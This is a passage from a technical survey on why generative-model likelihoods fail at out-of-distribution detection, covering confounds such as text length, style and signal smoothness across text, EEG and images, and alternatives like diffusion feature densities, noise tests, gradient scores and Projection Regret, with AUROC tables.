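Short texts also have noisier averages. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text in several languages, the standard deviation across human texts was 0.83 at 64 tokens and 0.42 at 512. If tokens were independent, eight times the length would have reduced it to 0.29, so part of the spread comes from differences between texts that don't average out with length. One such difference is the kind of writing. Human web text averaged −2.08 per token, human academic text −2.44, and machine-written text about −1.90, so the gap between the two kinds of human text was twice the gap between human web text and machine-written text.

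When texts are scored by total likelihood, length alone can produce a reversal as severe as any on images. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treated long posts from internet newsgroups as in-distribution and single sentences from film reviews as OOD. The likelihood under Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, had an AUROC of 0.008. Their notation leaves it unclear whether they computed this likelihood before or after training the model on the posts, but that should hardly matter given the difference in length. At 3 nats per token, a 20-token sentence would have a log-likelihood of −60, while a 300-token post would have one of −750 even if its familiar subject lowered the average loss to 2.5 nats per token.

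### Stop words, style and subject

Ren and colleagues compare an image's background to a text's stop words, which are its very common words. The analogy is reasonable for prediction, because a stop word, like a black pixel, is often easy to predict. It explains less well why detection fails, because the number of black pixels differs greatly between images of digits and images of garments, while most English prose uses stop words at broadly similar rates.

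Style is a better candidate. According to *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), detectors that rely on absolute likelihood tend to mistake formal human writing for machine output. The raw score separated formal from informal human writing with an AUROC of 0.78, although a detector of machine text should not separate them. Dividing the likelihood by a model's estimate of how probable the text is as human writing reduced this AUROC to 0.51. When the denominator was a language model trained on a broad collection of human writing, and was given its best weight, the detector's AUROC against New York Times text rose from 0.838 to 0.992. The likelihood ratio here removes an effect of style, much as it was meant to remove the effect of a black background in images.

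Stock phrases can also distort likelihood scores. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) used the perplexity of summaries written by a model trained on BBC news to detect out-of-distribution input. The AUROC was 0.826 when the input came from Reddit but 0.417, which is below chance, when it came from another news source, CNN and the Daily Mail. They mention that such models are known to sometimes summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A model that has learned this phrase may assign it a high probability even though it is useless as a summary. This could explain some of the low score on CNN and the Daily Mail, but they do not measure how much.

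*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates background from meaning more carefully. It defines background features as those that do not depend on the label, such as whether a review is about a film or a restaurant, and semantic features as those that do. The detectors were the per-token perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model, and the confidence of a classifier.

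| Trained on | OOD text | What changes | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Background | 0.757 | 0.561 |
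| Five kinds of news | Other kinds of news | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four kinds of encyclopedia entry | Other kinds | Meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity follows the background here, as it does in images, but it detects the shift well because the background is what changed. When only the topic changes, perplexity does worse than the classifier. None of the pairs is reversed, though swapping SNLI and MNLI changes the AUROC by 0.21, a milder version of the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The same work finds that language models easily fail on repetitive text, the closest textual equivalent of a smooth image, because a repeated phrase becomes very probable.

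### Ratios between language models

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the noise-trained ratio to short requests to a digital assistant. To train the background model, they replaced half of the words in each training sentence at random. They drew the replacements from the vocabulary either uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to its square root. The table gives AUROCs for a plain language model on two datasets: ROSTD, whose OOD sentences people wrote for the purpose, and SNIPS, with some kinds of request held out as OOD.

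| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, uniform noise | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Ratio, noise by frequency | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Ratio, noise by square root of frequency | 0.964 | 0.927 |

Of the three kinds of noise, drawing words by frequency is the closest to the stop-word idea, because the corrupted sentences keep roughly the normal share of common words. It was the best choice on SNIPS and the worst on ROSTD. On ROSTD, two of the three ratios did not beat the likelihood alone, although Gangal and colleagues write that ratios always do. All three also raised the false alarm rate on ROSTD, from 19% to between 20% and 42%, when the detector had to catch 95% of the OOD sentences. As with images, the right noise depends on OOD data that the user doesn't have.

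Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used a different background model, the pretrained language model. They fine-tuned a copy on the in-distribution text and took the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, much as Schirrmeister and colleagues had done with general photographs. The AUROCs below are for Llama-7B.

| In-distribution text | OOD text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
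| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests in SNIPS | Other kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in CLINC150 | Requests outside its classes | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Emails from Enron | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

These results are very strong, and most come from harder tests than a change of dataset. However, text length may partly explain the perfect score in the first row. If further training raises the log-likelihood of familiar text by 0.3 nats per token, a 300-token post gains 90 nats. A 20-token sentence would gain only 6 nats if its subject were familiar, and almost nothing if it were not. The ratio would then be higher for long texts, whereas the likelihood was higher for short ones. Cutting all the texts to the same length would show whether length contributed to the score.

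Text messages are the exception. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the pretrained model also assigns spam a low likelihood, and dividing by that likelihood cancels a useful signal. The ratio therefore does not meet *Resultant*'s condition that the background model favour the OOD data. A larger version of Llama did worse still on these messages, at 0.810.

The ratio can also give reversed results. For a model trained on mathematics problems, the ratio computed on the question alone scored 0.130 against yes-or-no questions on general topics. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had the model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer, which raised the score to 0.614. Only the ratio on the answer stayed above 0.5 in all six combinations of model and test set in their main results.

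### Brain recordings

The evidence closest to the image experiments comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk trained a generative model on two-second segments from 19 channels, sampled 100 times per second. Each segment has 3,800 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image. They edited held-out segments to imitate faulty equipment or processing, and measured whether the model gave the edited ones lower likelihoods. The table covers two collections of hospital recordings, TUAB and CAUEEG.

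| Edit | Likelihood, TUAB | Likelihood, CAUEEG | Typicality, TUAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.975 |
| Record at 200 Hz instead of 100 | 0.143 | 0.056 | 0.816 |
| Remove frequencies below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| Shuffle all the channels | 0.823 | 0.879 | 0.726 |
| Measure relative to one electrode | 0.950 | 0.992 | 0.937 |

Removing high frequencies smooths a signal, and the likelihood then fails at out-of-distribution detection as completely as it does on images of house numbers. Recording at twice the expected rate also makes the model's input smoother. The segments with the highest likelihoods are completely flat, like the single-colour images in the work of Serrà and colleagues.

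Removing low frequencies also raised the likelihood, though by less, and it leaves a signal that changes more quickly relative to its size. Smoothness therefore cannot fully explain the results. Both filters remove part of the signal, so the results fit an explanation based on overall variation or entropy better than one based on fine detail alone.

Bomatter and Gouk edit the same recordings that serve as the in-distribution test set, so differences between patients or hospitals cannot explain the results. They also show that the failure matters for a classifier that separates normal from abnormal recordings. Its accuracy was 80.5% on the original segments and 67.5% when the test also included the versions recorded at 200 Hz. Given equal numbers of each, its accuracy on the altered versions was only about 54.5%, close to guessing, and the likelihood would have rated most of those versions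 as more in-distribution than the originals.

### Why findings about pixels do not transfer directly

The confound is easier to generalise beyond images when it is described in terms of predictability rather than pixels. Flat EEG segments, single-colour images and repeated phrases are all easy to predict, and all tend to get high likelihoods. But correcting for this still requires a measure of predictability that suits the data. PNG compression is not a useful measure for sentences, and the best noise for a background model differed even between two sets of short requests. On brain scans, Schirrmeister and colleagues' ratio worked better with a background model trained on scans than with one trained on photographs. The design of the score also matters, as does the decoder distribution in a VAE.

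Knowing which statistic affects a detector's score is not enough to predict the direction of its errors. The same EEG model, which rates quiet signals as more normal, is nearly useless at detecting one edit and excellent at detecting another, because some faults remove variation and others add it. A detector's performance on one pair of datasets is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, unless the datasets in both pairs differ in the same way.

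The size of the error depends on how much the confound can change the likelihood. At eight bits per value, a CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits to store uncompressed, while a DNA fragment of 250 letters takes 500. An EEG segment has about as many values as the image, its neighbouring readings are also strongly correlated, and its reversals are about as severe. This agrees with the explanation based on dimension and correlation, but DNA, EEG and images differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

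Bomatter and Gouk's method of editing held-out data is easy to adapt to other kinds of data and needs no OOD examples. Text could be edited by shortening documents or repeating sentences, and tables by shrinking every feature towards its average. If an edit raises the likelihood without improving the content, the density rule is unreliable for detecting faults of that kind.

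## Whether diffusion models and learned features escape the bias

Nearly all the failures so far come from models that score raw data, such as pixels or electrode readings, and most of those models predate today's image generators. Perhaps a better generator would rank images correctly, or likelihood would work if it were computed on a more meaningful description of the image than its pixels. Researchers have tried both approaches, and scores other than likelihood.

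### Diffusion likelihoods

To train a diffusion model, researchers add Gaussian noise to an image at one of many strengths and have a network predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The same steps give a bound on the likelihood of an existing image $x_0$. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps of added noise, then

$$-\log p(x_0) \le \mathbb{E}\big[L_0 + L_1 + \dots + L_T\big],$$

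where $L_0 = -\log p(x_0 \mid x_1)$ measures how well the model recovers the clean image from a barely noised copy. The terms from $L_1$ to $L_{T-1}$ are, apart from constants, squared errors in predicting the noise at each level, and $L_T$ compares the fully noised image with pure noise. An image therefore gets a high likelihood if its noise is easy to remove.

Smooth images should also be easier for a diffusion model to denoise. If nine neighbouring pixels share one shade, averaging them removes eight ninths of the noise variance, whatever the picture shows, but neighbours don't help when the pixels vary widely and independently.

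In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on several photograph datasets and scored images by $L_0$ alone, because computing all 1,000 steps would have taken about a minute per image. As with Glow, the choice of training set had little effect on how the datasets ranked. The same was true when they used the error at step 64 or 512 instead, so the pattern does not depend on the faintest noise.

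Fuller likelihoods show the same reversal. *Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier results for the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.180 on SVHN and 0.520 on CIFAR-100. Subtracting file size raised the SVHN figure to 0.870 but the CIFAR-100 figure only to 0.568. With SVHN as the training set, the likelihood scored 0.974 on CIFAR-10. *The Signal in the Noise* used a continuous normalizing flow, a close relative of diffusion models that carries an image to noise along a smooth path and gives an exact likelihood. Trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.105 on SVHN.

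Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet photographs at 256×256 pixels. The model works on a compressed code, from which a decoder can rebuild the image, rather than directly on pixels. Its diffusion loss did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but failed badly on Textures, a collection of close-up surfaces. The model could often reconstruct noised textures accurately despite never having trained on that collection. A code that preserves enough detail to rebuild an image presumably also preserves its texture, so using a compressed code instead of pixels is not enough to remove the problem. Li and colleagues did not compare the scores with smoothness or file size, so it is unclear which property of the textures made them easy to reconstruct.

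### Why a better density can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues argue that a better density model would not reliably improve OOD detection. In their example, the in-distribution and OOD data are Gaussians with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. The model is also a Gaussian with variance 1, but its mean $\mu$ is adjustable. It fits the in-distribution data best at $\mu = 0$, but detection improves as $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, even though the fit becomes very poor.

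With $\mu = 0$, the detector rates −1.5 and 1.5 as equally unusual, although the OOD data lie mostly on the right, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A model centred far to the left rates larger values as more unusual, which is the ideal order for this pair and gives an AUROC of 0.921. But if the OOD data had mean −2, the AUROC of this badly fitted model would fall to 0.079, while that of the correct density would still be 0.855. The best detector therefore depends on the OOD data, and this example gives no reason to prefer a badly fitted density when those data are unknown.

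The experiment on real images uses features, the numbers a classifier computes just before it outputs a label. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet and fitted a Gaussian mixture to its features, with one cluster per class and a covariance matrix estimated from the training data. They gradually moved this matrix towards the identity matrix, under which the features in each cluster are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The likelihood of held-out ImageNet features fell, but detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the training set, improved at every step.

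This is probably because a fitted Gaussian divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 0.3 where the variance is 0.01 counts as much as a deviation of 3 where the variance is 1. Directions with little variance matter for describing the training features precisely but may have nothing to do with whether an object is new. In a related test on four classifiers, Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose which directions to keep, and detection improved by more than 10 AUROC points on average (on a scale of 100). The directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other test sets, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

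Models that fit their training data very poorly are also poor detectors. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with the lowest likelihoods on faces were poor at detecting CIFAR-10. As the likelihoods rose, detection first improved and then declined. Dauncey and colleagues also trained VAEs that generated incoherent images, and these scored only 0.35 to 0.67 on single images with either of the two detectors they tried. As noted earlier, an imperfect copy of a Glow can detect faces slightly better than the original. Together, these results suggest that a model needs to fit reasonably well, but that further improvements in fit have no predictable effect on detection.

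### Density in a classifier's feature space

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether pixels are to blame by training a diffusion model on features instead. The features came from ResNet-18 classifiers that OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, supplies for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. To get a likelihood rather than a bound, they replaced the model's random denoising steps with a deterministic path from features $z(0)$ to noise $z(T)$, governed by $dz/dt = f(z,t)$. The change-of-variables formula then becomes

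$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_T(z(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot f(z(t), t)\,dt.$$

The integral adds up how much the path stretches or squeezes space. Järve and colleagues also tried the noise term $\log p_T(z(T))$ alone as a score. A third score compares the error in predicting noise under each of the classifier's five most likely labels. An image counts as familiar if one label gives a clearly lower error than the others.

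The table gives average AUROCs. "Near" test sets resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, and "far" sets include house numbers, digits and textures.

| Score on ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
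| Noise term alone | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Noise-prediction error by label | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Single Gaussian, no correlations | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Best of six OpenOOD methods | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.939 |

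The likelihood scored 0.933 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the best-known reversal does not occur. The 0.865 against CIFAR-100 is more impressive, because its photographs have nearly the same image statistics as those in CIFAR-10, and pixel likelihoods barely beat guessing at telling the two apart. These results agree with the good results for CIFAR-10 embeddings in the tabular benchmark ADBench.

On ImageNet-200, a single Gaussian did better than the diffusion model, although the diffusion model had done better on both CIFAR datasets. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes or needed more training. Another possibility, based on Li and colleagues' argument, is that the diffusion model fitted the features better than the Gaussian but still detected worse. The published results include neither the held-out likelihoods that could separate these explanations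 nor a test of whether the feature likelihood depends on brightness, background or file size.

Järve and colleagues also show that low density is the best possible detection rule when OOD data are spread uniformly over the region in question. The numerator of the ideal ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$ is then constant, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by low density. In pixel space, uniformly distributed images are random noise, which pixel likelihoods detect almost perfectly, but images of house numbers are far from uniform. Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation could always make the OOD data uniform, but finding it would require knowing those data. The proof therefore identifies the assumption behind the density rule but does not show that classifier features satisfy it.

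### Testing the recovered noise

*The Signal in the Noise* keeps the pixel model but discards its likelihood. A perfectly trained flow maps images from its training distribution to noise whose 3,072 values behave like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The detector applies the flow to a test image and checks the output for two departures from that pattern.

The first check sorts the values and uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to measure how far their distribution is from a Gaussian. The second tests for repeating patterns by computing the power at each frequency in the noise and dividing the standard deviation of these powers by their mean. For independent Gaussian values, the expected ratio is 1. A vector that alternates between 1 and −1 has all its power at one frequency, so with 3,072 values the ratio is about 55. The detector ranks each statistic against those of held-out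 familiar images and keeps the higher rank.

The idea resembles the earlier white-noise test on the prediction errors of PixelCNN++. The table compares it with other scores from the same flows.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood minus PNG size | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
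| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The noise test works in both directions and needs no labels, outside images or pretrained classifier. The paper also includes one of the few direct checks of whether a score still depends on an image statistic. It plots each score against PNG size for CIFAR-10 test images and fits a quadratic curve, which can also detect a U-shaped relation. Likelihood and typicality scores depend strongly on file size, but the noise test's score does not.

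Background still affects some images, however. When an image has a large area of constant colour, that area remains visible in the noise the flow maps the image to, and the Anderson–Darling statistic flags the image. This happens to CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers. The old bias is reversed for these images, because an empty background now makes a familiar image look out-of-distribution, but they may be too rare to affect the curve for file size.

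Results were also mixed on CIFAR-10 photographs altered with 19 kinds of corruption. The noise test averaged 0.85 and likelihood 0.59. On blurred images, the noise test scored 0.75 and likelihood 0.20. But the corrupted photographs still show the same objects, so the noise test responds to more than content.

The choice of statistics is also somewhat arbitrary. Li and colleagues point out that the all-zero vector looks highly atypical of Gaussian noise when judged by its length, but perfectly typical when judged by the mean of its values. *The Signal in the Noise* acknowledges that no single test can detect every kind of dependence.

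The same paper gives evidence on image resizing, a suspected cause of the conflicting LSUN results. It cites DiffPath, a 2024 detector that measures how quickly an image's path to noise changes and how much the path bends. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, DiffPath scored 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging an image blurs it, and the detector had apparently relied on the blur. The table's results use shrunken faces, which may be why 0.671 is the lowest figure for the noise test.

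### Gradients in place of likelihoods

Dauncey and colleagues score an image by how much the model's weights would have to change to accommodate it. After training, familiar images should produce only a small gradient, because the weights already suit them. An unfamiliar image should produce a larger one, even if its likelihood is high. For each layer $j$ with weights $\theta_j$, the method computes

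$$f_j(x) = \big\|\nabla_{\theta_j} \log p_\theta(x)\big\|^2.$$

These values differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers would determine the result if the values were simply added. Dauncey and colleagues instead fit a separate Gaussian to $\log f_j$ for each layer, using held-out familiar images, and flag an image whose values are jointly improbable.

Gradients with respect to the model's weights also do not depend on how an image's values are encoded. Changing the encoding adds a term to the image's log-density to account for how the conversion stretches the space, but that term does not contain the weights, so its gradient is zero. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the log-likelihoods changed by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, compared with an original gap of about 1.1 between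 CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Independence from the file format does not imply independence from smoothness or contrast. For a one-dimensional Gaussian model with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the two gradients are

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^3} - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

The first, for the mean, is smallest at the centre, so its size ranks inputs exactly as the density does. The second, for the standard deviation, is zero at a distance of one $\sigma$, so it behaves like a typicality test. The image properties that affect the score therefore depend on the layers.

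The table gives AUROCs for single images. The averages cover all 20 pairings of five datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, road signs and small ImageNet photographs.

| Trained on | OOD images | Glow, typicality | Glow, gradients | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.341 | 0.566 |
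| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.697 | 0.964 |
| Road signs | SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.466 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.284 | 0.357 |
| Average | | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.726 |

Gradients help a lot with Glow but only slightly with diffusion models, where they do much worse on the best-known pair. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers (1,353, against 276 in the diffusion model). They did not plot the gradient score against file size or brightness, so the score's remaining errors could come from the same confounds or from new ones.

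### Projection Regret and shared backgrounds

Projection Regret is a diffusion method designed to cancel the background. Choi and colleagues, a different group from the one that varied the brightness of faces, used a model to partly noise unfamiliar images and then remove the noise. With too little noise the image hardly changes, and with too much the model generates an unrelated one. At intermediate noise levels, the background stays roughly the same while the object turns into something from the training set. They call the result a projection, $\Pi(x)$.

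The distance $d$ between an image and its projection should reveal an unfamiliar object, but the background also changes a little and may cover most of the frame. The method therefore projects the projection again and subtracts the second distance:

$$S(x) = d\big(x, \Pi_\beta(x)\big) - d\big(\Pi_\alpha(x), \Pi_\beta(\Pi_\alpha(x))\big).$$

The subscripts are noise levels, and the score averages over random noise. The projected image already shows a familiar object, so projecting it again should mainly change the background.

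Suppose a model trained on churches turns a bridge into a church. With invented numbers, the distance is 0.30 for the bridge and 0.22 for its projection, and subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 0.08. A real church with a busy background has distances of 0.34 and 0.33, so its score is 0.01. Using the first distance alone would have marked the church as more unusual than the bridge.

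The main distance measure was LPIPS, which compares two images through the features of a pretrained network. The table gives AUROCs for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues removed artificial noise from the resized LSUN and ImageNet images and dropped classes that overlap with CIFAR-10.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distance only, LPIPS | 0.966 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
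| Projection Regret, LPIPS, one pair of noise levels | 0.986 | 0.760 | 0.828 | 0.795 |
| Projection Regret, LPIPS, several pairs | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.837 | 0.814 |
| Projection Regret, the model's own features | 0.917 | 0.734 | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| Projection Regret, SSIM | 0.328 | 0.629 | 0.650 | 0.620 |

Subtracting the second distance helps most on the photographs that resemble CIFAR-10, as intended, but the choice of distance matters even more. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure using a formula, with no learned features. With SSIM as the distance, the reversal on house numbers returns, so projection alone does not remove the bias.

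Choi and colleagues also ran a test with matched backgrounds, which most of this literature lacks. The training images were digits on coloured backgrounds, and the OOD images were other digits on the same backgrounds. Projection Regret, which used no labels, scored 0.990. This is strong evidence that it can detect a change of content when the background carries no information, although a digit on a plain colour is a much easier case than an animal in a landscape. In another test, they treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as familiar and the other nine as OOD. The average score was 0.855, with a low of 0.697 for cats. The method remains weak when there are many familiar classes, scoring only 0.577 with CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as OOD.

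### Imported knowledge and the choice of a relevant difference

In several of these successes, a pretrained network may have supplied the knowledge of objects that the generative model was supposed to learn. ResNet-18 learned its features from the labels of the familiar classes, and LPIPS takes its features from a network trained on other photographs. In the method that adds noise according to similarity, the pretrained network's similarity measure was enough by itself for detection.

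Järve and colleagues' results support the objection. Using the same classifiers, the distance to the nearest training features did better than the diffusion likelihood in all six columns of their table. The features evidently accounted for most of the detection performance, and the density model added nothing beyond what a simple distance provides.

Pretraining can include the classes that a detector later has to recognise as new. Li and colleagues compared 54 classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some of the classifiers had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. Among the best classifiers, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply while accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. A high AUROC may therefore partly reflect earlier exposure to the supposedly unfamiliar objects.

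The objection applies to some methods more than others. The noise test and the gradient scores use no pretrained features. Projection Regret still scored 0.917 on SVHN when it used the generative model's own features, and that model was trained only on CIFAR-10 images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training this kind of model also requires a measure of distance between images, often LPIPS.

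A reply to the objection is that every detector needs some outside choice about which differences matter, because every new photograph differs from the training photographs in some way. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, in which dogs and cats are equally common. A model that learns the frequency of each breed correctly will give any one dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed. Dogs will then look far more unusual than cats, which does not help to detect aeroplanes. Using only two categories, dog and cat, would suit that purpose better, but nothing in the photographs determines that this is the right level of detail.

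Dauncey and colleagues see no meaningful boundary between the content of CIFAR-10 and that of small ImageNet photographs, and question whether a detector trained without labels should be expected to separate these benchmark datasets.

The reply justifies using pretrained features, but their success still isn't evidence about density estimation. The reply also doesn't show that a classifier's features encode the right choice. A classifier learns only the differences that help it separate its own classes. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A Gaussian model of the features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, although the classifier was 95% accurate on its own three classes.
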